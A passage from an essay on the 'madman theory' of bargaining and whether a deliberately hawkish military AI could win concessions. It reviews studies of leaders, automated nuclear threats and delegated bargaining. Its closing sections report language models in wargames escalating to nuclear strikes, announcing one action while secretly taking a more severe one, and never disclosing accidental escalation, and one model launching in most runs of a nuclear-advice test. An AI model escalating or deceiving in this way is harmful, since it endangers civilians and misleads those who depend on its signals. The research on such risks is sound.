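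Moscow noticed some of the activity but showed little sign of fear. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), written on 27 October, lists only a few military measures unusual enough to be possible responses. Two Soviet missile ships heading for an Egyptian port had turned back and joined other Soviet vessels off Somalia, probably in part because three American ships were nearby. But Somalia's president had just been assassinated and a coup had followed, so the analysts thought the Soviets were reacting to local events rather than to a worldwide alert. They saw no general alert in the Soviet Union and no "acute concern". The memo was written three days before the alert ended, so it does not cover the full Soviet response.

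The American commanders didn't know what the alert was for. On 6 November General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that its success was hard to measure because its objectives were unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* recounts that State Department historians later had full access to the classified record and still found no definitive explanation. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to press Hanoi, or to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China during the two countries' border dispute. Burr and Kimball favour the Vietnam explanation, and cite Haldeman's diary for 17 October, in which Kissinger speaks of signals meant to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese.

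Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged the operation ineffective and dangerous. The Soviets may never have connected the ships and bombers with Nixon's state of mind, so the alert is better evidence about sending such a signal than about its effect on someone who believes it. Nixon also lost some control of the alert. The paper reports that officials and commanders resisted some of his orders and carried out others only in part, or more vigorously than he had asked. A rival watching those forces would have learned about the American military's habits as well as the president's intentions.

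### Mad about one thing or about everything

McManus argues that the theory is true of only some kinds of madness. She builds on Ellsberg's distinction between extreme aims and a failure to calculate, and adds a second one. Madness is situational if it concerns a single issue or appears only when someone provokes the leader. It is dispositional if it affects everything he does.

The next table applies her argument to the earlier example, in which war would cost the target 1,000. The percentages are invented.

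| How the target sees the leader | Chance of war if it refuses | Chance of war if it complies | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Impulsive when provoked | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Extreme about this issue only | 95% | 0 | 950 |
| Impulsive at any time | 1% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Extreme about everything | 95% | 70% | Nothing |

In the last row, the target expects more demands whatever it does. If giving way now would also weaken the target, so that it would lose 1,400 in a later war, it would lose 980 on average by complying and 950 by refusing. It would then do better to resist even if the thing demanded were worthless. McManus therefore expects extreme aims to help a leader only when those aims seem limited. An impulsive temper may help if others must provoke it, but it won't move a determined opponent who can tolerate some risk.

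Her clearest example of a limited obsession is Adolf Hitler in 1938, when he demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called him "half mad" that September, but after meeting him told the cabinet that he showed no signs of insanity. British officials thought Hitler cared so much about the Sudetenland that he would certainly fight for it. He also assured Chamberlain that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Chamberlain and several colleagues believed or at least hoped that this was true, and Britain gave way. That hope disappeared when Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Britain promised to defend Poland, and went to war over it in September.

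In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers a six-month ultimatum to leave Berlin. American officials had worried for years that he was emotional and might act without thinking of the consequences. The British feared that a firm reply would provoke him and wanted to offer concessions. President Eisenhower accepted that risk because he thought retreat would badly damage his country's position. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959.

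By then some Americans suspected that Khrushchev's rages were an act, including Nixon, who came to that view after visiting Moscow as vice president in July 1959. Ten years later, as president, Nixon tried to persuade the Soviets that he was unstable.

McManus chose her cases to see whether her argument was plausible, and she acknowledges that other things influenced the outcomes. Britain's dread of another war would have made Chamberlain reluctant to fight even a leader he thought sane. Still, as her theory predicts, officials privately discussed whether the other leader would stop once he had what he wanted.

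### Reputations for madness

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, tested the madman theory on a large set of leaders. She used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed. She then looked at whether other states started militarized disputes with the leader, which tests general deterrence, and whether the targets of disputes the leader started responded with military action.

McManus (2020), in a correction to *Crazy Like a Fox*, fixed an error in her measure of relative power. The corrected results cover 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders and 759 disputes. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely to face a challenge as leaders with none. A strong reputation was much more harmful. In the average pair, the yearly chance of one leader starting a dispute with the other was 0.7%, and her estimates imply that a strong reputation on the target's part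 would raise this to about 6%. (This percentage and those below for crises are calculated from her coefficients.)

McManus's result held when she allowed for the disputes leaders had recently started, and when she compared mad-seeming leaders with otherwise similar ones. These checks address the possibility that leaders who seem mad might attract more trouble because they start more of it. She also measured reputations a year in advance, which reduced the risk that newspapers were repeating what hostile governments said about leaders those governments already planned to confront. Leaving out quotations or American news sources made little difference.

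The evidence from crises is weaker. A target that would otherwise have a 42% chance of responding with force, about the average, has a 59% chance when the challenger has a strong reputation for madness. But only about 15 of the 759 disputes had such a challenger, and the effect disappears if reputation is averaged over five or ten years instead of one.

The balance of power also matters. The next table shows the chance that the target responds with force, again starting from 42%.

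| Challenger's reputation for madness | Challenger has 20% of the two states' military power | Challenger has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| Slight | 15% | 39% |
| Strong | 38% | 68% |

A slight reputation for madness seems to help weak states, while a strong reputation for it seems to hurt powerful ones. McManus's explanation is that powerful states have difficulty promising peace because they can easily attack again after getting their way, so their targets need to trust the leader's restraint. This fits the findings on crises better than those on deterrence, where a reputation for madness did more harm to weak states than to strong ones.

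These results weaken the case for a great power to deploy a frightening AI to win concessions. A weak state might gain from seeming a little reckless in a crisis, but it would probably face more crises.

A reputation for madness can also hurt leaders at home. In five survey experiments, perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages over foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home, which could cancel the foreign advantages. Seitz and Talmadge (2020) are more sceptical of the foreign advantages. In *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, they argue that adversaries often miss the message or don't believe it, and that even those who believe it may get no assurance that giving in would bring them peace.

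The debate has revived because of Donald Trump. In 2019 he claimed that an approach his critics called "crazy" had brought North Korea to the negotiating table, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons. *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory*, an August 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, suggests that he may be using the same strategy towards Iran, but openly, whereas Nixon used it in secret. It describes repeated claims of impending peace followed by more fighting. This may be because Iran doubts his promises, as McManus's theory would predict, or only because the two sides want incompatible things.

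### When hawks make peace

Nixon also went to China in 1972, and people often say that only a known anti-communist could have done it. A hawk may find it easier to make peace because his own public trusts him not to do so lightly.

Suppose voters think it equally likely that an old enemy is sincere or is setting a trap. A dove would make peace with 90% of sincere enemies and 60% of insincere ones, while a hawk would make peace with 50% of sincere enemies and 5% of insincere ones. Voters should then put the chance that the enemy is sincere at 60% if a dove signs a treaty and 91% if a hawk does.

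*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) used a formal model to study how such domestic pressures affect leaders deciding whether to risk cooperating with an adversary. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tested the idea with survey experiments and found that hawks had an advantage at home when they sought reconciliation. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it and were more likely to see him as a moderate. The advantage remained even if the attempt failed.

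This benefit comes from the trust of the hawk's own citizens, whereas in the delegation models a hawkish delegate is supposed to frighten the rival into conceding more. The two benefits can conflict, since the rival may doubt that a hawk's offer of peace is sincere. A hawk gains his citizens' trust this way only if he is selective. In the example, voters learn about the enemy from his treaty because he would have refused most bad ones, and they would learn nothing about the enemy from a hawk who signed treaties at random.

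### Whether voters choose hawks to bargain for them

The models of Jackson and Morelli and of Krainin and Slinkman predict that countries will choose hawkish leaders, but don't show that real voters pick hawks for the concessions they might extract.

Election results alone can't show whether voters choose hawks to gain leverage over the other side. People may also vote for a hawk because they are afraid, share his views or like his economic policies. A rise in support for hawks during a crisis might rule out economic policies, but it would still fit the other two motives. To support the delegation model, researchers would have to find voters who prefer a leader more willing to fight than they are themselves, because they expect the other side to give way to him.

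Seeming mad hurts a leader at home, which suggests that any such preference has limits. Voters have to live under the leader they choose, and one who frightens foreign governments may frighten voters too. They might tolerate more aggression in a military AI than in a president because it would make fewer decisions about their daily lives, although they could not vote it out.

### What carries over to a machine

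Hawkish leaders can still judge when to back down. Khrushchev could threaten war over Berlin, then drop the matter when he saw that Eisenhower would not give way. He also had much to lose. The British ambassador in Moscow thought him less dangerous than Hitler partly because he had a normal family life, and noted that he had lost a son in the Second World War. An AI has no such history and may not fear loss, so a rival would have less reason to expect it to back down.

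The human capacity for rage may make a threat believable. Pauly and McDermott argue that a leader who keeps full control of his nuclear weapons can still make a credible threat, because emotion or psychological bias might lead him to carry it out against his own interests. Replacing him with an unemotional machine would remove that source of credibility. The machine's designers would have to supply another, such as a fixed rule or a lower estimate of the losses from war.

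McManus's distinction between limited and general madness is the most useful finding for designing a hawkish AI. An AI with limited madness might value one island enormously and everything else normally, much like the Hitler that Chamberlain hoped he was dealing with. A rival could give up its claim to the island and expect to be left alone. An AI that saw little harm in war in any dispute would resemble the leader in the last row of the first table, and a rival might prefer to destroy it early. The first kind of AI is close to the narrow delegate that defends one island and otherwise waits for orders. But the rival must also believe that the obsession is limited, and Chamberlain was wrong to believe that about Hitler in 1938.

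An unreliable AI would be worse than either. If it sometimes attacked because of a fault, the rival would face much the same danger whether or not it complied, as it would with a leader who acted impulsively whether or not provoked. Erratic software would deter only if its errors were more likely after a provocation than before one, though some governments might be tempted to present it as usefully unpredictable.

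The statistics also may not apply to machines. The leaders in McManus's data mostly came to power for reasons other than their supposed madness, and their countries didn't appoint them as bargaining devices. Their reputations came from years of speeches and quarrels, which an AI would not have. The data are better evidence of how rivals react to someone they already fear than of whether a government could create that fear on purpose.

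### How researchers could settle it

An experiment could separate the possible causes. Officers and diplomats would read about a territorial dispute and decide how much to concede, how much to spend on weapons and whether to attack first. The researchers would vary whether a person or an AI made the other side's decisions, whether that decision-maker was hawkish about one territory or about every dispute, and which side was stronger. If McManus is right, a decision-maker who is hawkish about only one territory should win more concessions than an ordinary one, while one who is hawkish about every dispute should provoke more spending and more attacks, especially when its state is the stronger side. If the results were the same for people and AI, the history of human leaders would be stronger evidence about AI than it is now.

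Her data could also help if someone separated news reports that describe a leader as fixated on one issue from those that describe him as dangerous in general. Soviet records from October 1969 might show whether anyone in the leadership connected the American alert with Vietnam, and whether they thought Nixon was unstable or only pretending.

A separate experiment could test why voters choose hawks. Jackson and Morelli's model predicts that citizens will want a biased leader when the rival can make concessions to avoid war, and an unbiased one when it cannot. Researchers could describe the same enemy to two groups, tell only one group that the enemy could make concessions, and ask both to choose between a hawk and a moderate. If the hawk is equally popular in both groups, people are choosing him for some reason other than the bargains he might win.

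## Experiments with automated threats and hired bargainers

McManus could only study leaders who already seemed mad, and such leaders may differ from others in many other ways. In an experiment, researchers can vary only who would carry out a threat. Political scientists have used surveys to compare nuclear threats from people and machines, and economists have studied laboratory games in which people bargain through agents.

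### A Russian threat to launch automatically

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports the final version of the experiments behind *Out of the Loop*. Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. In the scenario, Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries "at the first sign" that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

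Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision to launch. Others read that Russia's AI would make it, launching automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should help to cross it.

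Schwartz and Horowitz put these questions to 800 British adults in September 2023. Automation raised respondents' estimates of the chance of a nuclear launch by 12.3 percentage points. It also made them less willing to defy Putin. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when it was not. People who found the threat more believable were less willing to defy it, as the theory of commitment predicts. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing the line, perhaps because of Britain's promise to Estonia or because they thought Russia was bluffing.

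In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the survey with about 1,060 people. They left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might allow someone to override it. Automation still made the threat more believable, but the fall in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. In their *War on the Rocks* essay, they report that credibility rose by over 13 points among more than 1,000 members of the public. This figure apparently comes from the second survey, so the milder wording doesn't seem to have weakened the effect on credibility. But the new wording didn't mention an override either, and many participants may have assumed there was none.

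Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. In the 2023 survey, they found no significant change in any of these. Participants already felt threatened by Russia and opposed disarmament when Putin controlled the launch, which left little room for automation to have an effect. The survey therefore can't rule out that automating a threat would provoke these reactions, especially compared with making no nuclear threat at all.

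### Fear of an accident

In the 2023 survey, automation also added over 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons accidentally, even if NATO stayed behind the line.

This fear weakens the assurance that must accompany a threat. Suppose, using invented figures, that a participant thinks Putin is 50% likely to launch if NATO crosses the line, and that an accidental launch is 30% likely if it does not. Crossing the line then adds 20 points of risk. If automation raises both figures by the amounts in the survey, they become about 62% and 43%, and crossing the line adds slightly less than 20 points. The participant therefore has no more reason to comply than before.

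Schwartz and Horowitz suggest instead that fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down. Fear could have this effect if backing down ended the crisis and Russia then switched the machine off. If Russia left the machine on to protect its new conquest, the danger would remain. The participants in 2023 did become less willing to defy Putin. They may have expected compliance to reduce the risk of an accident, or they may not have compared the risk if they complied with the risk if they defied him.

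### How members of Parliament responded

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz presented the scenario to 117 British members of Parliament, using the milder wording. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions of the threat, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a launch if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
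| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

Automating the threat seems to have deterred some MPs without changing how likely they thought a nuclear launch was. They put the chance at about 39% whether a person or a machine controlled the launch, but support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of roughly ten MPs.

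One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for the machine, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. But an MP who is sure the chance is 39% faces the same average risk as one who thinks it equally likely to be 9% or 69%. Uncertainty would make the second MP more cautious only if he disliked not knowing the odds. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this caution to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any finite cost. But that argument applies to any chance above zero, so an MP who accepted it would have given in to Putin's own threat as well.

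Their other explanation is that an MP could more easily justify a retreat to voters by saying that the machine was unprecedented. This fits the results better because it doesn't require MPs to believe that a launch is more likely. It also resembles Johnson's suggestion that a leader loses less prestige by backing down from a machine than from another leader. If this explanation is right, officials could make concessions to a machine even if they think it is no more dangerous than the person it replaced.

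The MPs' answers are better evidence than the public's of how politicians would respond, although few MPs are nuclear experts and a British government would not poll them to decide such a matter. In their essay, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects in their surveys "meaningful but modest" and note that large shares of MPs and the public did not change their views.

### What the surveys leave open

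In the scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed that the machine was on, but a real government would have to convince its rivals. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly so that a retreat would be embarrassing, or tell the target in private. They also argue that the target only needs to think that the machine might be on.

The effect would probably shrink as participants grew more doubtful that the machine was on. If they had thought this only 25% likely, and had otherwise treated the threat as Putin's own, the gain of 12.3 points would have fallen to about 3. To test whether people reason in this proportional way, a survey would have to vary the evidence that the machine is on.

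The machine in the scenario was also an automated threat rather than a hawkish AI, so participants did not have to guess its aims or whether it would consider Estonia worth a nuclear war. The surveys therefore support the claim that removing a human decision can make a threat more believable, but they did not test whether people would concede more to an AI that makes its own decisions and gives less weight to losses.

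The choice of Russia makes the results harder to apply to other countries. Putin had already accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, so replacing him with a machine added less resolve than replacing a hesitant leader would. But Russia had also made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out, which gave participants a reason to doubt Putin and perhaps to take a machine more seriously. Britain's nuclear weapons and its promise to Estonia gave participants reasons to stand firm whether they faced Putin or a machine.

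Schwartz and Horowitz also tried a third version in which the nuclear threat was only implicit, and found strong evidence that it was less believable and less effective than either explicit threat. A leader who had only hinted at nuclear war might therefore strengthen the threat by stating it plainly. This would require no automation, and the leader could still call off the launch.

### Bargaining through other people

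The surveys asked people what they would support. In laboratory games, players make the decisions themselves, and researchers can see how often the players fail to agree.

People who bargain face to face in the laboratory usually reach efficient agreements, but real negotiations often break down. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) proposed that real negotiations break down because agents usually conduct them for the principals. In their experiments, bargaining became substantially less efficient when agents replaced the principals.

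The loss from failed deals can easily outweigh what an agent gains for his principal. Suppose a house is worth 100 to its owner and 140 to a buyer, so that a sale creates a gain of 40. If the owner negotiates for himself, he always sells at 120 and gains 20. A tougher agent sells at 124, but one sale in six falls through. The owner's average gain is still 20, while the buyer's falls from 20 to about 13. A study of hawkish delegates must therefore count the failed deals as well as the terms of the successful ones.

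Delegates can help their principals for reasons unrelated to commitment. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum and a responder accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. Proposers won a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, both when they had to use a delegate and when they could choose. A proposer in this game makes a single offer and cannot revise it, so he doesn't need a delegate to commit himself. Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that there must be some additional reason to delegate.

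Perhaps responders blamed the delegate for a mean offer, or were reluctant to punish an owner who had not made the offer himself. If they blamed the delegate, a state might get away with harsher demands when a machine makes them. But people might blame a government more for building a machine to make such demands.

Responders who delegated did worse. When proposers could not observe the terms of the delegation, they offered less because they thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok's example had predicted that responders who hired an agent would get better offers.

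A small change in expectations could explain the lower offers. Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide and knows that the other side will accept $5. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that the responder would refuse $3, offering $3 earns him $4.20 on average (60% of $7), so he offers $5 and keeps the other $5. Now suppose he faces a delegate and knows nothing about the delegate's instructions. If he thinks the chance of refusal is only 20%, offering $3 earns him $5.60 on average, so he offers $3.

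A government could make the same mistake with a secretive AI programme. If its rivals assume that a machine will take any deal that is better than none, handing negotiations to one could make the government look weaker. The government would have to disclose enough about the machine to convince them otherwise.

### Whether owners choose aggression

In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann found that owners rarely chose to pay a sales bonus. The earlier example of two firms shows how much an owner who pays one relies on the rival's response. The table gives firm 1's profit when a bonus of 3 leads its manager to make 6 units.

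| Firm 2's output | Price | Profit of firm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the predicted cut) | 3 | 18 |
| 3.33 | 2.67 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 4 (no cut) | 2 | 12 |

Without a bonus, firm 1 earns 16. With one, the owner gains only if firm 2 makes more than two thirds of the predicted cut. He gains at most 2, and he loses 4 if firm 2 ignores the bonus. The people playing firm 2's manager might well ignore it if they resent being pushed around. That need not be irrational, since they may care about fairness as well as money.

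Owners may prefer to encourage aggression by rewarding managers for outperforming a rival. Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues let owners choose between a contract based on profit and revenue and one based on performance relative to the rival. Owners chose relative performance more often, as the model predicted. Managers responded to their contracts in the expected direction but tended to produce more than predicted. Owners also weighted the two parts of the manager's reward more evenly than the model predicted.

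A manager paid for relative performance has a reason to harm the rival, which makes him a closer match for a hostile AI than a manager who likes sales. In the market above, a manager who subtracts a third of the rival's profit from his own firm's profit will make 6 units minus a third of whatever the rival makes. If both firms have such managers, each makes 4.5 units and earns 13.5. Each owner would lose by changing the weight alone, but both would earn more, 16 each, if neither manager cared about the rival. (These figures are calculated for this example and do not come from the experiment.)

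The two experiments produced different results on what owners want, perhaps because they offered owners different alternatives. Huck and his colleagues offered a contract that rewarded only profit, which gave cautious owners a simple way to avoid aggression. For military AI, the equivalent would be a machine that weighs gains and losses as its government does. Governments with that option might also avoid a hawkish machine, particularly if they doubted that their rivals would give way.

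### Handing a negotiation to an AI

An owner can choose an AI's preferences much more freely than those of a person he hires. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a "preference selection game", in which people first choose the aims of their AI agents and the agents then bargain. A common finding in the theory of delegation is that a principal wants an agent who is less desperate than he is to reach agreement. If everyone can build such an agent, the result may be a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from bargaining. This is a conjecture about AI, though it resembles the outcome in the theoretical market when both owners pay a bonus.

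Bargaining skill also affects the terms an AI wins. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites a 2025 study that found "large disparities" in how good a deal different AI agents could get. A state whose AI wins better terms may therefore have a more skilful negotiator rather than a more hawkish one. Experiments on aggression have to hold skill constant, or researchers may attribute to hawkishness gains that a cautious but equally capable model would also have made.

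People may also be unwilling to let the AI act for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. Each game lasted nine turns.

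If red chips are worth 20 cents to the proposer and green chips 60 cents, he gains 40 cents by trading seven red chips for three green ones. If his partner values red chips at 50 cents and green ones at 60, she gains $1.70, and the group's total surplus rises by $2.10. A player who held out for better terms might get a larger share of that surplus, or might lose the trade.

Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each:

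- An advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself.

The same language model provided all three kinds of help, and players could always act without it. When Zhu and colleagues asked players which game they preferred, 44% chose the one with the advisor and 19% the one with the delegate. Yet only the delegate significantly increased the groups' total surplus.

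The model's proposals created more surplus than people's own in all three games. But with the advisor and the coach, players often changed or rejected its suggestions and went back to trading much as they would have without the model. Zhu and colleagues call this the "human filter", and the delegate did better because its proposals bypassed it.

The delegates made trades that benefited both sides, so they were not hawkish. Players who were not using the AI gained 21.6% more surplus when others delegated. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as a question for further research whether AI delegation makes people more or less cooperative, and the answer may depend on what the agents are trying to do. Delegating also did not commit players, because they could take back control on the next turn. Each player decided privately on every turn whether to use the AI, so the others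 could not know whether a player or the AI had made an offer.

The players' reluctance is relevant to military AI because, if officers revised a hawkish AI's demands as the players revised the advisor's suggestions, they would bring those demands closer to what they would have asked for themselves. But a game played for chips worth a few cents is poor evidence of how officials would behave in a crisis, when they might keep more control for fear of an error or leave more to the AI for lack of time.

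### When better terms are worth the failed deals

Whether an aggressive negotiator is worth having depends on how often it fails to reach a deal and how much its principal loses each time. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100. An ordinary negotiator reaches agreement 95% of the time and gets 50 when it does. An aggressive one gets 60 when it reaches agreement, but fails more often. The table shows the failure rate above which its principal would do better with the ordinary negotiator.

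| Loss if there is no agreement | Ordinary negotiator's average result | Highest failure rate worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 42.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 5.9% |

In most laboratory games, players who fail to agree lose only the deal itself, as in the first row. The aggressive negotiator can then fail about four times as often as the ordinary one and still be worth using. A failed negotiation between armed states may start a war, so their situation is closer to the last row, where one additional failure in a hundred negotiations would cancel the benefit of better terms. An AI that performed well in commercial bargaining could therefore be a bad choice for a military crisis, even if it behaved the same way in both.

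The calculation also leaves out the rival's choice of negotiator. If both sides use an AI that insists on 60, they cannot agree unless one AI backs down. A trial in which only one side has an aggressive AI will therefore make aggression look better than it is.

### Tests that would separate commitment from other effects

Researchers could repeat the survey about Estonia and vary the evidence that the machine is on, from a Russian announcement to a confirmed intelligence report. They could also vary the machine: one that follows a fixed rule, one that decides for itself and gives little weight to Russian losses, and one that Putin can overrule. Participants should estimate the chance of a launch both if NATO crosses the line and if it holds back. A machine that raises both estimates equally makes the crisis more frightening without giving NATO more reason to comply.

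A laboratory game could measure actual concessions. Chlass and Miettinen use a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer makes an offer and the responder simultaneously names the lowest offer he will accept. They add commitments that are impossible or extremely costly to undo, and study how these affect the division of the money and the number of failed deals. Researchers could replace the commitments with AI delegates of equal skill, some cautious and some hawkish. They could also vary whether the proposer knows the delegate's aims before making an offer, and whether the responder can change those aims afterwards.

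If hawkish delegates work by committing their principals, they should receive larger offers than cautious ones only when proposers know their aims and expect those aims to stay fixed. If they do so even when proposers know nothing about their aims, something other than commitment must be the cause, perhaps how people feel about bargaining with a machine. The researchers should then let both sides appoint delegates and deduct money from both when they fail to agree. If players keep choosing hawks as the deduction grows, the race to the bottom is a real danger. If they return to cautious delegates, the fear of not reaching agreement may be enough to stop it.

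## How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries on the brink of war to see how hawkish the models are by default. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

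### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

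On each turn, a model chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a severity score, which the models could not see. All-out conventional war scored 100, a tactical nuclear strike 450 and full nuclear war 1,000.

Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved simultaneously and saw each other's announcements and actions only afterwards. At the nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made the action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew that the extra severity was unintended.

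At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 95% of the games. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's summary of the research, reports threats of nuclear strikes in the same percentage of games. Payne's count may include games in which a model only made threats, because his scale ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above an actual tactical strike. Full nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

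Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing. The mildest action any model took, returning to the positions held before the crisis, made up about 7% of choices. But Payne did not have people play the same game, so the results don't show that the models were more hawkish than human players would have been.

### Whether the aggressive models won

Some of Payne's scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others could run for up to 40 turns. The table leaves out models' wins against copies of themselves.

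| | Average severity, no deadline | Games won | Average severity, deadline | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 6 of 6 | 198 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 1 of 4 | 180 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 0 of 4 | 200 | 6 of 8 |

Aggression alone does not seem to explain which models won. GPT-5.2 did better when it was aggressive, losing every game in which it was restrained and winning most of the others. But in the games without deadlines, Claude and Gemini were about equally aggressive, and Claude won all of its games while Gemini won only one. Skill may explain part of that difference, because Claude predicted its opponents' moves much more accurately than Gemini did. With deadlines, Claude was as aggressive as GPT-5.2 and usually lost.

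The scoring also favoured aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and the amount depended on the gap between the two actions. A side that got five points ahead won outright. In one game between two copies of Claude, the side that was almost four points behind threatened to destroy cities while the other made a lesser nuclear threat. The gap of 500 between these actions was enough for the trailing side to win the game. The rules awarded it the territory even though the other copy had not given way. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths.

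In Jackson and Morelli's model, by contrast, a hawkish leader gains only if the rival decides to pay him. Victories in Payne's game are therefore weak evidence that a hawkish delegate would win concessions.

Some of the victories depended on surprise, which is the opposite of commitment. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini expected another conventional attack on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Claude's announcements were also poor warnings. When it acted at the middle or high levels, its actions were more severe than announced 60% to 70% of the time.

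### Whether threats made opponents yield

Opponents usually did not back down. They reduced the severity of their own actions after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear levels. After actions at or above the level of a tactical strike, the rate fell to 18% by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" (27%), about the same rate as for nuclear-level actions overall.

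These figures do not show whether the threats helped. Without a threat, opponents might have de-escalated 10% of the time, which would mean the threats worked fairly well, or 40% of the time, which would mean they backfired. The rules also discouraged yielding, because the side that took the milder action lost territory.

A reputation for following through on threats made little difference to whether opponents de-escalated. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the explicit threats and often failed to act on them, and its opponents detected this. Claude issued 34 and usually carried them out. Yet opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. Payne found that opponents exploited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint in the games without deadlines.

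Payne's games also have the selection problem. He told one side in every game to press for advantage, so he could not test whether an aggressive model would stop a crisis from starting.

The games between two copies of the same model resemble the earlier examples in which both states appoint the same kind of delegate. Two copies of Claude, each of which considered the other highly credible, reached the nuclear levels by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and only hinted that they might use nuclear weapons. These were single games with different scenarios, so they are only suggestive.

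Accidents made assurance harder. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents treated them as deliberate. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne's instructions had prompted the models to consider it.

### The same model in different tests

GPT-5.2 also took part in two other studies, which asked for single decisions instead of running whole games.

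*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In about half, the model had to choose how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, with five options from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model answered every question five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, but recommended either using or threatening to use them in 8% to 23%.

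In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models with a much cruder choice. The model advised a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the other country and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions contained nothing about civilians or ethics, and Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win.

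| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Reached that level in all 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Touchent | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

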